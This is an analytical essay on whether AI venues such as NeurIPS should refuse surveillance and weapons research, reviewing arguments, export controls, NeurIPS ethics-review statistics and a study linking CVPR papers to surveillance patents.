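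In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021), Radiya-Dixit and colleagues showed that newer systems could defeat such protective changes to photographs. Open research helped both sides here, but the side doing the surveillance had the advantage, because whoever has collected the photographs can wait for a better model, while the people in them can't go back and alter the copies.

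A preprint makes a method public even if no conference accepts it. The transparency argument is therefore a good reason not to suppress research, but a weaker reason for a venue to approve it. Acceptance mainly adds scrutiny by reviewers, who may find errors or ask for further tests.

### Defence as a legitimate purpose

The United Nations Charter recognises a right of self-defence, and voters in most democracies are willing to pay for armed forces. Someone who accepts both has little reason to treat all research for those forces as wrong.

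Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology who has had US Army funding, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that armed robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it could hold its fire until it was sure whom it was facing, and it wouldn't shoot out of fear or anger. Arkin later supported a moratorium on deploying such weapons until they could meet international standards.

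If he is right, refusing research on targeting could lead to more civilian deaths. But that depends on machines reliably telling civilians from fighters, and on commanders using them to show restraint rather than to strike faster. A conference can't ensure that restraint by publishing a paper on how machines can tell civilians from fighters.

Defenders of military research also argue that refusals would mainly constrain open societies. A professor in Europe or America needs publications and can change topic, whereas a scientist in a Chinese police laboratory may have to continue whatever a conference decides. This argument has some merit, but refusals put pressure on academics in both China and America, and much less on state employees in either country. Chinese academics want NeurIPS papers too, and American weapons laboratories can also work without publishing. Refusals would weaken democracies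 more only if their armed forces relied more on universities. The funding calls that Widder and colleagues read show that the Pentagon seeks help from universities, but they cannot be used to compare it with China's armed forces.

The argument from defence is also hard to reconcile with the argument from transparency. An engineer who wants her country to have an advantage over its enemies has good reason to do the research but little reason to publish it. Open publication suits basic research best, because outside criticism improves the work and students can learn from it.

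### The dispute at *Nature Human Behaviour*

In August 2022 *Nature Human Behaviour* published the editorial "Science must respect the dignity and rights of all humans". Stavroula Kousta, the journal's chief editor, argued that principles of benefit and harm should cover all research about people, including people who never took part in a study.

The accompanying guidance, Springer Nature's *Editorial Principles and Guidance*, gives editors considerable power. They may "in severe cases" refuse or retract content that undermines a group's rights and dignities, or that "could reasonably be perceived" to do so, even if an institution's ethics committee approved the research. The guidance lists public policies that undermine human rights among the indirect harms of publication. An editor could easily apply this guidance to a paper on recognising Uyghurs by their faces.

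The critics worried about what else an editor could apply it to. The psychologist Steven Pinker called the journal "an enforcer of a political creed", according to City Journal's *And Yet It Moves*. Bo Winegard, a social psychologist, predicted that editors would apply such vague criteria inconsistently. Rauch repeats one of Winegard's examples, a study finding that gay men are on average more promiscuous than straight men. Editors might call it stigmatising and never learn that it could have helped reduce sexually transmitted infections.

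Cordelia Fine, who studies the history and philosophy of science, is more sympathetic to the journal's aims. In The Conversation's *New ethics guidance for top science journals*, she agrees that science can harm social groups and that their rights may sometimes override academic freedom. But she objects that people can describe almost anything as a right, a harm or an offence against dignity. Groups with political, religious or commercial interests could therefore demand the retraction of findings they dislike, and editors protecting a brand might give in. She wants editors to look harder for hidden bias, for instance by commissioning reviews from critical experts, but would not give them the power to reject papers based on predicted harm.

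Rauch, who is gay, asks how a harm test would have worked in 1956, when American psychiatry classed homosexuality as a mental illness. The psychologist Evelyn Hooker showed other psychologists anonymous personality assessments and found that they couldn't tell which came from gay people. Her study helped end the classification in 1973. Rauch suggests that editors who shared the prejudices of the time might have refused the study as socially harmful.

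In security research, a future committee might likewise decide that exposing flaws in police cameras endangers the public, or that software for anonymous communication helps terrorists. If the rule's only criterion is "harm", the committee could cite it for either decision. Liberties' *Science and Politics* argues more generally that both the left and the right have interfered in science and probably will again.

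Clark and colleagues give some evidence that researchers already avoid difficult subjects. In a survey of faculty at American four-year colleges and universities, 34% said their peers had pressured them to avoid controversial research. But the survey covered academics in general, and Clark and colleagues report more support for censorship in the social sciences and humanities than in science and engineering.

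Their main objection to censorship also applies better to findings than to tools. If reviewers keep rejecting evidence against a claim, the published literature may make a false claim look true. A journal that refuses a method for steering missiles withholds credit for a device but doesn't mislead anyone in this way, so the case against refusing it has to rest on the other arguments.

Rauch and Fine wrote within about two months of the guidance, so they could only predict how editors would use it. The biologist Jerry Coyne, another critic, reported on his blog, Why Evolution Is True, that Kousta had walked the statement back "a bit" in a talk in January 2025. His post, *Nature Human Behavior is back, this time touting "allyship"* (2025), links to the video.

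### The limits these critics accept

Hardly any of these people want research without limits. The signatories of *An Open Letter to the Communications of the ACM* (2020), who include Domingos, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson and Judea Pearl, known for his work on causality, come closest. They want scientific work judged on merit, and debate "free of prior restraint as to topic or viewpoint". Taken literally, this would rule out the NeurIPS weapons clause. But they were responding to boycotts and attempts to get researchers fired, and they didn't discuss what the law should forbid.

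Domingos took a softer line on weapons the following month. In Quillette's *Beating Back Cancel Culture* (2021), he attacked NeurIPS for threatening to reject papers that "create or reinforce unfair bias", which he considered an ideological test. He called another ground for rejection on the same list, "a primary purpose of harm or injury", less controversial.

Others accept different limits. Winegard wrote in Quillette (2022) that most academics readily accept limits that protect research participants. The blogger wyclif, in *How (not) to approach controversial genetics research*, thinks nobody should develop new biological weapons. Clark and colleagues say it may be reasonable to consider harm before publication when the harm is "extreme, tangible, and scientifically demonstrable", as with research that raises the risk of nuclear war or a pandemic.

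Not all supporters of open publication trust governments to set the limits. Rauch criticises the American government for obstructing research on gun violence and the medical benefits of cannabis. Anyone who wants to leave the matter to governments therefore needs to distinguish laws that restrict research from laws that restrict how its results are used. For example, a law against scanning crowds restricts the police but leaves researchers free to study how scanning works.

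### Ethics boards, funders and export controls

University ethics boards, an alternative to conference reviewers, examine a project before it starts, but they mainly protect participants. *Nature*, in an editorial quoted by the Swiss research magazine Horizons, said that existing frameworks were "generally silent" about effects on people who had not taken part. In the United States this is deliberate, as federal rules tell boards not to count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy, among a study's risks.

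A board could therefore approve the hypothetical study of how people walk because the volunteers consented, without considering the demonstrators whom the police would later identify. A project with no human participants may never go before a board.

Funders can set broader conditions, and set them before anyone has spent money or built a system. Horizon 2020, the European Union's research programme from 2014 to 2020, paid only for work focused exclusively on civil applications. It also required applicants to assess whether others could misuse their results. A funder can ask for reports during a project and stop paying, whereas conference reviewers usually see only the finished paper. But a funder's conditions bind only the people who take its money. A defence ministry will fund what it wants, and a large technology company can pay for its own research.

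Export controls legally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries, but they largely exempt the research that conferences publish. President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (1985) set the American policy that fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. Under the directive, the government should classify any such research it needs to keep secret.

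The main American export rules exempt technology that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research can be basic or applied work in science, engineering or mathematics, provided that researchers in that area normally share such results and the team hasn't accepted restrictions on publishing for commercial or security reasons. A team can lose the exemption if a sponsor can forbid publication. The exemption doesn't cover equipment, so a professor who can publish a method for tracking drones may still need a licence to ship the tracker abroad. The separate rules on arms exports have a narrower exemption for research at American universities.

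China is considering something similar for work that is already public. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of AI agents that serve national defence and restrict exports of voiceprint recognition, which identifies people by their voices. But the draft exempts technology that somebody has already published in an academic paper or released as open source, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). The consultation closed on 15 November.

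The American exemption protects researchers who intend to publish. The Chinese exemption, as these reports describe it, covers what is already public, so it doesn't settle whether a researcher may publish a restricted method.

These exemptions weaken the argument for leaving limits to export law. China's proposed controls would cover a voice-recognition method while a company kept it private, but not once it appeared in a published paper. A venue that accepts such a paper because it expects the authorities to control the technology may therefore help remove it from their control. Governments have a sensible reason for these exemptions, since they can't recall a paper that anyone may already have copied. But the exemptions leave the decision about publication largely to researchers, funders and venues. Export controls also concern buyers abroad, so they don't stop a country's own police from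 using a method.

### When the state is the customer

Governments are often the customers for surveillance and weapons research. They pay for it, employ some of the authors and use the results, so asking them to set the limits seems to mean asking them to regulate their own purchases.

One reply is that the parts of a state can check one another. A court can stop a police force from using face recognition even if the interior ministry paid for it, and a legislature can cut a weapons programme. Voters can also remove legislators, but not a program committee. This reply is good where courts are independent and the press can report what the police are doing. Even there, lawmakers often exempt the uses at issue, as the European Union did for military and security uses in its AI Act.

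Leaving limits to governments doesn't work for research on Xinjiang. If scientists at China's Ministry of Public Security submit a paper on identifying people there, the government that would set the limits is also their employer. A researcher in a democracy might face a similar problem, because foreign police forces can read her paper but aren't subject to her country's courts.

Defenders of open publication can still argue that bad government elsewhere doesn't make editors good judges of policing, which is a serious objection to giving editors broad power to refuse papers. But in a case like Xinjiang, the facts may be clear enough that an editor needs no special expertise. Clark and colleagues' exception for extreme and demonstrable harm could arguably cover such a case, although their own examples are catastrophes such as nuclear war.

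They would want evidence before that exception became routine. They suggest asking scientists to forecast the harm from controversial papers, then comparing the forecasts with what happened. They would also compare retraction with milder responses, such as publishing a critical commentary or leaving the paper alone. Some earlier research suggests that people overestimate the harm from scientific findings and underestimate the benefits, but that research concerned reactions to findings, not police use of a working tool.

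## The case for judging papers one by one, and the record of NeurIPS ethics review

Supporters of case-by-case review want venues to consider what each paper is for, without banning surveillance or weapons research as a subject. Reviewers would flag worrying papers, specialists would advise on them and authors would make changes, with rejection only in rare cases. NeurIPS has worked roughly this way since 2020, so the approach has a record to check, although the published figures are patchy.

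The chairs who ran the process in 2021 wrote in a blog post, *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021), that ethics reviews were to be "educational, not prohibitive" and to prompt reflection. They therefore assigned ethics reviewers even to flagged papers with no prospect of acceptance, so that the authors could use the advice in later work.

The best argument for judging papers one by one is that reviewers can treat two papers on the same subject differently. For instance, they can accept an audit of police face recognition that a ban on surveillance research would block. They can also ask for changes instead of refusing a paper. In 2021, ethics reviewers asked some authors to run more experiments, use a different dataset or restrict who could obtain their code.

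A campaigner like Moreau could object that such advice improves the paper but still leaves the police with the method. A defender of open publication could object that the advisers are judging social effects they can't foresee. The second objection is easier to answer, because a mistaken request for an extra paragraph takes up an afternoon of the authors' time, while a mistaken rejection could lose one of them a job. The first is more serious, and the answer depends on what ethics reviewers ask authors to change.

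### The prison-term paper

In 2019 EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, published a paper on a neural network that predicts prison sentences. Trained on a large collection of Chinese court cases, the network predicts the prison term for each charge against a defendant, and from those the whole sentence. *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* (Leins, Lau and Baldwin, 2020) asked whether the conference should have published the paper, who should have decided and on what basis.

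The reviewers looked first at how the researchers obtained and handled the data. The court records were public, but the paper mentioned no ethical approval and no contact with the defendants or the courts. The researchers had removed first names but left surnames and places, which could identify people from small communities or ethnic minorities. If a court later overturned a conviction, the dataset might still imply that the person was guilty. The researchers could have addressed many of these problems by seeking approval, consulting legal authorities and documenting the data properly.

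The model's purpose was a harder problem to fix. The researchers had suggested that judges could use the model to check other judges' decisions. This intended use worried Leins and colleagues, so they didn't see the problem as mainly one of dual use. They asked how much weight a judge should give to the prediction, and what biases the model had learned. They thought one could argue that algorithms should have no part in decisions about a person's freedom. If that is right, better documentation wouldn't have made the paper acceptable.

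For comparison, they mentioned an earlier dataset for predicting whether a court would find violations of human rights, such as torture or an unfair trial. They considered that use closer to "social good", though the dataset's documentation also had gaps. Both papers are about predicting legal decisions from text, so a reviewer who accepted the human rights paper and refused the sentencing paper would be making a judgement about courts and punishment.

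EMNLP's reviewers had no rule for making such a judgement in 2019. The call for papers covered anonymity, duplicate submission, originality and truthfulness. The 2020 call added a right to reject papers on ethical grounds, which Leins and colleagues welcomed as a first step. But they doubted that ACL, the association behind the conference, should act as an "ethical gatekeeper" or had the resources to do so, and they left open the question in one of their headings, "Who Decides Who Decides?" They favoured requiring a structured description of every new dataset, and suggested that authors who release code or models might also have to assess the risks.

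### A flagged paper under the 2026 procedure

Suppose that the invented study on recognising masked demonstrators by their walk had gone to NeurIPS in 2026.

NeurIPS (2026) gave reviewers of all papers from 29 May to 25 June to write their reports. A reviewer who was sure that the study broke the Code of Ethics would have ticked "clear major concern", which leaves the matter to the area chair, and one who was unsure would have ticked the box for human rights and surveillance. NeurIPS tells reviewers who flag a paper not to lower its score as well before the ethics review, because they should flag only concerns that would justify rejection if they proved correct. The 2021 chairs aimed to prompt reflection. The threshold is now much higher, so a reviewer who only wanted the authors to think harder might leave the box empty.

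The flagged study would then have gone to ethics reviewers, who each take up to five papers. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) set aside 6 to 20 July for most of this work and kept a reserve period until 13 August for late requests. Under NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024), ethics reviewers decide whether the flagged concern is valid, look for other concerns and judge whether the authors have done enough about them. The authors don't have to remove the risk completely.

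The ethics reviewers would probably have accepted the data and objected to the aim of identifying protesters. They could have recommended a discussion of the right to protest, limits on who could obtain the trained model, or a different demonstration of the method. At that stage, the authors could have replied and promised changes but could not have uploaded a revised paper.

Even if the program chairs had rejected the paper as an extreme case, the rejection might not have been final. NeurIPS says that when it has rejected papers over ethics, it has given the authors detailed guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

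On the pattern of earlier decisions, the likeliest outcome for a technically strong paper is acceptance with a longer discussion of its risks.

A paper can also be rejected over ethics without being flagged. On the 2026 review form, the two lowest overall scores cover papers with "unaddressed" or "incompletely addressed" ethical considerations, among other faults. One of these scores may contribute to a paper's rejection, but the conference wouldn't necessarily count that as an ethics rejection.

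### What happened to flagged papers

In 2020, the first year of NeurIPS ethics review, ethics reviewers saw only the 13 papers that had both strong technical reviews and an ethics flag. According to the program chairs, as quoted by Computational Complexity, four "were rejected because of ethical considerations" and seven were accepted conditionally. Some of the seven needed a rewritten discussion of risks, and others needed changes to the research itself, such as removing a problematic dataset. The quoted account does not give the outcome for the other two.

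Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues write in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds until 2021. The chairs' account and reports from the time contradict this. According to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact*, Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, said that accepting a flagged paper would also depend on a positive assessment from the ethics reviewers. After the decisions, VentureBeat's *AI Weekly NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change* (2020) reported four rejections on ethical grounds. Technical reviewers took part in those decisions, so "solely" may be strictly true, but all four papers had strong technical reviews, and it is hard to see another reason for rejecting them.

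In 2021 reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions to the main track, about 2.9%. The chairs accepted eight papers conditionally, and all eight eventually got in. They rejected one because, according to Bengio and colleagues, its authors couldn't realistically have fixed the ethical problem before the final version was due. The separate track for datasets and benchmarks joined the process late. Reviewers flagged ten of its papers, and one was rejected partly over ethics.

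The fall from four rejections to one is larger than it looks, because many more papers had ethics reviews in 2021. Most of those papers would have failed on technical grounds, so it is fairer to compare only the technically strong ones. NeurIPS accepted 16% of the flagged papers in 2021, or about 42, which makes one rejection among roughly 43 strong papers, compared with four among 13 in 2020. The chairs may have become more lenient, or reviewers may have flagged milder problems, but the published figures don't show which.

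There are two conflicting sets of figures for 2022. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) counts 419 flagged papers in the main track and 81 in the datasets track, 500 in all. A year later, NeurIPS (2023) gave 362 and 112 for the same conference, 474 in all. A few late flags can't explain the difference, since the later count is lower for one track and higher for the other. Neither post mentions the discrepancy.

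In the datasets track, Luccioni and colleagues confirmed ethical issues in 31 of the 81 flagged papers. They classed the issues as minor in two papers, serious in 25 and severe in four. The ethics chairs recommended rejecting or conditionally accepting those four, but the post by Luccioni and colleagues doesn't give the final decisions.

In 2023 reviewers flagged 502 of 13,321 papers, 395 in the main track and 107 in the datasets track. NeurIPS also broke down the main-track flags by subject, but calculated the 2023 percentages from the previous year's total of 362. It therefore listed the 122 flags for discrimination, bias or fairness as 33.7% of flagged papers, when they were 31% of 395. NeurIPS reported that the rate of these flags had nearly tripled. The count rose from 47 to 122, but much of the increase may come from a change to the form. In 2022 reviewers could flag a paper without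 choosing a subject, or choose "I don't know", and in 2023 they had to name at least one.

The organisers also welcomed a fall in the share of flagged papers in the datasets track, from 25% to 11%, as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. The number of flags fell only from 112 to 107, while submissions more than doubled. The share may have fallen because authors became more careful or because reviewers became less careful.

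NeurIPS published less about its ethics reviews after that. NeurIPS (2024) reported 958 flags among 17,491 submissions (5.48%), but no outcomes. The fact sheet from NeurIPS (2025) lists 641 ethics reviewers but not the number of flags. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) and *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) give no ethics figures. NeurIPS does not appear to have published any for 2026 so far.

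| Year | Submissions | Flagged | Accepted conditionally | Rejected over ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | 13 reviewed; total flags not given | 7 | 4 |
| 2021 | 9,122 (main track) | 265 | 8 | 1, plus 1 dataset paper in part |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 500 or 474 | Not published | Not published |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | Not published | Not published |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | Not published | Not published |
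| 2025 | 21,575 (main track) | Not published | Not published | Not published |

None of these figures separates weapons or surveillance from other subjects. The closest category in 2021, "inappropriate applications and impact", was also the largest, with 52 papers. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether or how often NeurIPS has enforced its ban on research aimed at making weapons more lethal.

### Two committees, two sets of flags

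The system depends on ordinary reviewers noticing the right papers, and in 2021 NeurIPS happened to test whether they do. To measure how consistent its decisions were, the conference chose 10% of papers at random and gave each to two separate committees. Among the 882 papers in the ethics comparison, the first committees flagged 23 and the second flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both.

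Some overlap would occur even if the committees had flagged papers at random. The second committees flagged 22 of 882 papers, about 2.5%, so random flagging would have matched about 0.6 of the first committees' 23 papers (23 × 22 / 882). The actual overlap was three papers, about five times as many. Random flagging would produce three or more matches only about one time in 50, so the committees were probably responding to real differences between the papers.

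They were still very inconsistent. The two committees made the same choice on 843 papers, flagging three and leaving 840 alone. That is 95.6% agreement, but most of it comes from the fact that hardly anyone flags anything. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. It is 0 when two judges agree as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree every time:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

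Random flagging at the same rates would have produced about 838 matching choices, or 95.0%. The committees matched on about 5 more papers out of a possible 44, which gives a kappa of about 0.11. This estimate is rough because it rests on only three papers flagged by both committees. With five, kappa would have been 0.20, which is still poor agreement for a process that can end in rejection. Of the 23 papers the first committees flagged, 20 would have gone through without an ethics review if only the second committees had read them.

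The specialist ethics reviewers agreed more often. Two of them assessed each of 202 flagged papers. Based on the percentages that Bengio and colleagues report, both saw an ethical issue in about 39% of these papers, neither did in 35%, and they disagreed on the other 26%. The same calculation, treating the two reviewers as interchangeable, gives a kappa of about 0.49. The comparison is imperfect because the ethics reviewers saw only flagged papers and could join the same discussions. For about 35% of papers, they also disagreed about whether the authors had adequately acknowledged the issue. Still, the comparison suggests that the weakest step was choosing which papers to send them.

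Some reviewers used the ethics flag for papers they disliked, for example because the results were badly presented. That may be one reason NeurIPS accepted flagged papers less often than others, so the lower rate isn't evidence that ethics review was blocking them. In 2022 the chairs found no apparent issue in 103 of the 419 flagged papers in the main track and 50 of the 81 in the datasets track.

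For surveillance, the papers that reviewers missed matter more than the ones they flagged. Late in the 2021 process, the chairs searched all submissions by keyword and found papers on surveillance, and on generating faces or voices, that no reviewer had flagged. In 2022 they searched again, for terms such as "surveillance" and "facial recognition", and found more papers with clear ethical issues that reviewers had missed. Neither year's post gives a number. Such papers may have looked routine to reviewers who work on similar problems.

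### What authors admit and reviewers request

NeurIPS has also relied on authors to describe the harm their work could do. Ashurst and colleagues collected all 1,898 impact statements from 2020, when the conference required them. The statements averaged 169 words, and 10% of authors, including 25% of those with theory papers, in effect declined to write one. Authors used words related to "positive" more often than words related to "negative", and words related to "strength" about twice as often as words related to "limitation".

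Statements on computer vision, where much surveillance research appears, averaged 166 words, while those on language processing averaged 223, even excluding one very long statement. Length is a crude measure of how much thought researchers gave to a statement, but these averages don't suggest that vision researchers considered their work especially sensitive.

NeurIPS made the separate statement optional in 2021. Liu and colleagues read a random sample of 231 papers accepted after the change and found some discussion of social impact in only about a third. In 14% the authors mentioned malicious users, but only 11% proposed a way to reduce harm, and five papers (2%) put one into practice. In one paper the authors warned that others might use their algorithm to identify minorities and discriminate against them. They wrote that "it should be ensured" that nobody could misuse the method, but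 didn't say who should ensure it.

Liu and colleagues also read that year's 96 public ethics reviews. In two-thirds of them, the reviewer asked the authors to add something, usually more discussion or documentation, and in only 6% to remove something. About half included requests to identify or discuss a problem, and about a quarter included suggestions for reducing harm. Authors who replied were usually willing to take at least some of the advice. But the ethics reviews of 215 rejected papers remained private, so the sample consists mostly of accepted papers and may leave out the worst cases.

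These requests partly confirm the campaigners' fear. One ethics reviewer noticed that a paper's method for identifying people from their decisions would interest the police. A paragraph admitting this would make the paper more honest and might warn a regulator, but the method would work just as well. Changes such as replacing a dataset or limiting the release of code are exceptions, because they affect what other people can use.

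Case-by-case review also has trouble with harm that builds up across many papers. One ethics reviewer noted that people could misuse a type of image generator, but saw nothing unusual about the paper under review and didn't consider the risk a reason to refuse it. That is fair to the authors, who shouldn't be penalized for the faults of a whole field. But if every reviewer reasons this way, a field can produce a complete surveillance system in small steps without anyone objecting to any paper. To prevent this, a venue would need a rule about the subject, which supporters of case-by-case review hoped to avoid.

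### Clearer rules, searches and trained staff

Some of the errors came from badly designed forms and would be easy to prevent. In 2021 the organisers mistakenly listed plagiarism as an ethical issue, so reviewers flagged it. In 2022 reviewers had nowhere to explain their flags, and ethics reviewers sometimes couldn't work out what the problem was. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* require reviewers to give a written reason with each flag. Writing the reason takes a few minutes and makes it harder to flag a paper just for being bad.

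Clearer rules help most with factual questions, such as whether an ethics board approved a study. They help less with questions of purpose, because two reviewers can understand a rule against endangering people in the same way and still disagree about whether police cameras at a protest endanger anyone. NeurIPS's 2024 guidelines complicate these judgments by asking ethics reviewers to consider whether a concern depends on culture and "may not be a worldwide issue". This advice is sensible for a joke in a dataset, for example, but a reviewer could also follow it and pass a police system that is lawful and widely accepted in the authors' country.

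Publishing decisions might make ethics review more consistent than adding rules would. Court judges become more consistent partly by reading earlier cases, but NeurIPS authors can keep the ethics reviews of accepted papers private, and those of most rejected papers too. Lance Fortnow wrote that, without seeing the process, he couldn't say what criteria the chairs had used for the four rejections in 2020. NeurIPS could publish short summaries of its decisions, without names or identifying details, so that next year's reviewers would know what had counted as an extreme case.

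Keyword searches take little effort, and they have already found surveillance papers that reviewers missed. The 2021 chairs recommended running them systematically and sending the results straight to ethics review. A search applies the same test to every paper, so flagging would depend much less on whether a paper happened to get an attentive reviewer. Authors could evade the search by writing "person re-identification" instead of "surveillance", and it would also return audits of police systems and papers on disease surveillance. But these false alarms would do little harm, because the search only selects papers for a human to read.

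A language model could look for the same idea in different words. NeurIPS tried something related in 2024. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a model checked 234 papers against the conference's checklist for authors. But the papers came from volunteers, and checking compliance with submission standards is a different task from finding a military purpose that authors would rather not mention.

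Trained staff would probably help most. At the 2024 ACL conference, reviewers flagged 391 papers. Ethics chairs screened them before assigning specialists and judged that 75 needed a full review, according to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024). About 20 papers then left the process because they were rejected or withdrawn. Of the 56 decisions reported, one was for no issue, 24 were for minor issues, 27 were for major issues and four were recommendations to reject. At NeurIPS in 2021, by contrast, both specialists found nothing wrong with about a third of the papers they read.

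ACL's figures probably overstate how well its screening works, because an ethics chair also took part in the final decision and may have been reluctant to find that a full review had been unnecessary. Screening flags also misses papers that no reviewer has flagged. To catch those, a venue would need to combine the two methods, using a search to find candidates and experienced chairs to discard the harmless ones.

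NeurIPS would need a lot of staff to judge papers one by one. If each of the 958 papers flagged in 2024 had received two ethics reviews, the conference's 377 ethics reviewers would have had to write about five each, the most it asks of a volunteer. ACL's 2025 chairs aimed to screen flagged papers within 48 hours, according to the *Ethics Chair Handbook*, and doing that at NeurIPS might take a paid team.

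Reviewing papers one by one probably works better for judging how research was done than for judging what it is for. NAACL accepted seven papers conditionally in 2021, and most of the conditions concerned how research on people had been carried out and approved, according to its *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021).

### What reviewers don't know about the funder

The funder's name is sometimes the best evidence of a paper's purpose, but ethics reviewers don't see it either. If the invented study's stated aim had been to find lost hikers, an ethics reviewer might never have thought of demonstrators, even if the interior ministry had paid for the work.

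NeurIPS already holds some information that its reviewers don't see. Authors must list their employment history in an online profile, and the conference uses the last three years of it to stop colleagues from reviewing one another. Ethics chairs could use the same records to check whether a flagged paper's authors work for a police ministry or an arms maker. But the profile doesn't list grants, so it wouldn't show whether a professor has police funding.

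The conference could collect funding statements at submission and show them only to the ethics chairs, and only for flagged papers. Ordinary reviewers would still judge the science without knowing who paid for it. But a chair who sees a defence ministry's name might look for reasons to object to a paper that would otherwise have passed. Authors might also be as vague about their grants as they are about their work's applications.

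It would take less work to compare the funding statement with the stated purpose after acceptance, when the authors submit their final version. Most comparisons would reveal nothing important, and military funding doesn't break the Code of Ethics. The comparison would matter if a paper presented its method as a way to track birds and the grant was for guiding missiles. NeurIPS can investigate a possible breach of its code even after accepting a paper, but someone would first have to read the funding statement.

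## Does published research reach surveillance and weapons systems?

A conference that refuses a paper can keep a method from the police or an army only if they use published research. If they get their methods from classified laboratories and private companies instead, refusal can't prevent harm, though someone who accepts the complicity argument might still support it.

Researchers can rarely trace a method from a paper to a working camera or drone. In *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, Garcia and Katirai (2026) explain that the necessary data is seldom public unless a whistleblower releases it. Most evidence is therefore indirect and comes from patents, research topics, co-authors, funding and contracts.

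### From CVPR papers to patents

In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues linked more than 19,000 CVPR papers from 1990 to 2020 with more than 23,000 patents that cited them. *Nature* published the study in 2025.

A team of six read 100 of the papers, all from 2010 or later, and one patent citing each paper. For every document, they recorded the most specific kind of human data the technology could extract.

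| What the technology targets | Papers (of 100) | Patents (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the body, mostly faces | 35 | 27 |
| Whole bodies | 36 | 38 |
| Places people use, such as homes, offices and streets | 18 | 16 |
| Other traces of a person, such as preferences or location | 1 | 5 |
| Unspecified "images" or "objects" | 9 | 13 |
| Only non-human data | 1 | 1 |

The first four rows add up to the study's best-known result, that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people. The press release for the *Nature* version, carried in Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, gives the same figures.

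For the full collection, Kalluri and colleagues searched the patents for keywords. While reading the sample, they had listed words that suggested a technology was aimed at people. They checked each word against ten random patents and dropped the unreliable ones, such as "store", which usually meant storing data. They counted a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained any of the remaining words, and counted a paper as used in surveillance if at least one such patent cited it.

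By this measure, surveillance patents had used 50% of the 664 patent-cited papers from the 1990s and 79% of the 2,327 from the 2010s. The number of papers they used rose more than fivefold, from about 330 to about 1,840. Each decade covers eight years, because CVPR skipped two years in the 1990s and the team left out 2018 and 2019, whose papers were too recent for most patents citing them to have appeared. Most of the rise came from general growth, since the number of papers cited in any patent grew by a factor of 3.5, while the share used in surveillance patents grew by a factor of about 1.6.

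At 74% of institutions and in 83% of countries with at least ten papers cited in patents, most of those papers were used in surveillance patents. Kalluri and colleagues conclude that the field as a whole contributes to surveillance, not just a few rogue laboratories.

They also found that authors often use the word "object" for people. One paper on classifying objects never mentioned humans in its text, but a figure listed "person" and "person sitting" among the objects in tiny print. In 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, Myra Cheng, one of the researchers, said that this habit makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences. The wording could also hide papers from keyword searches like those at NeurIPS.

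### What a patent citation shows

Of the links between papers and patents checked by hand, over 99% were correct, though the linking method found only about 78% of the links that existed.

A citation shows that somebody involved in a patent thought the paper was relevant. The paper may be the basis of the invention, general background, or an older method that the inventor claims to have improved. Even if the inventor relied on the paper, the invention may never have become a product. For example, China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent from an academy under the provincial government of Fujian, China, for an AI system that would use cameras, sound sensors and official reports to warn the police of a developing protest. The patent's purpose is clear, but the patent alone can't show that the police have installed the system.

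Many police and military uses of published research also don't appear in patents. A police laboratory can copy a method from a paper without patenting anything, and an army may keep its version secret.

The rule for counting papers makes the 79% harder to interpret. Surveillance words appeared in about 11,000 of the 23,000 patents, or roughly half. If they appeared in a random half of the patents, a paper cited in one patent would have a 50% chance of counting as used in surveillance, rising to 75% with two patents and 94% with four. A paper on a popular general method would therefore almost always count, even if most of the method's uses had nothing to do with surveillance.

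### How broad the definition is

The keywords included "prisoner", "military" and "facial recognition", but also "hand", "man", "office", "street", "pedestrian" and "recommend", so a patent for stopping a driverless car before it hits a pedestrian would count as a surveillance patent. The hand-read sample has the same problem to a lesser degree. One paper about dividing a scene into objects was counted among the papers on human spaces because its example was a picture of the inside of an office. Without the categories for places and other traces, the figure falls from 90% to 71% for papers and from 86% to 65% for patents.

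Scholars disagree about what surveillance means. Garcia and Katirai use Christian Fuchs's definition, which limits surveillance to gathering information in ways that involve actual or potential harm, coercion or domination. They contrast it with a neutral definition, under which surveillance is paying attention to a person or to information about them. Kalluri and colleagues begin with something close to the neutral definition, then draw on scholars who think surveillance can't be separated from control. Their 90% figure measures how much of computer vision is about people, not how much of it helps anyone control them.

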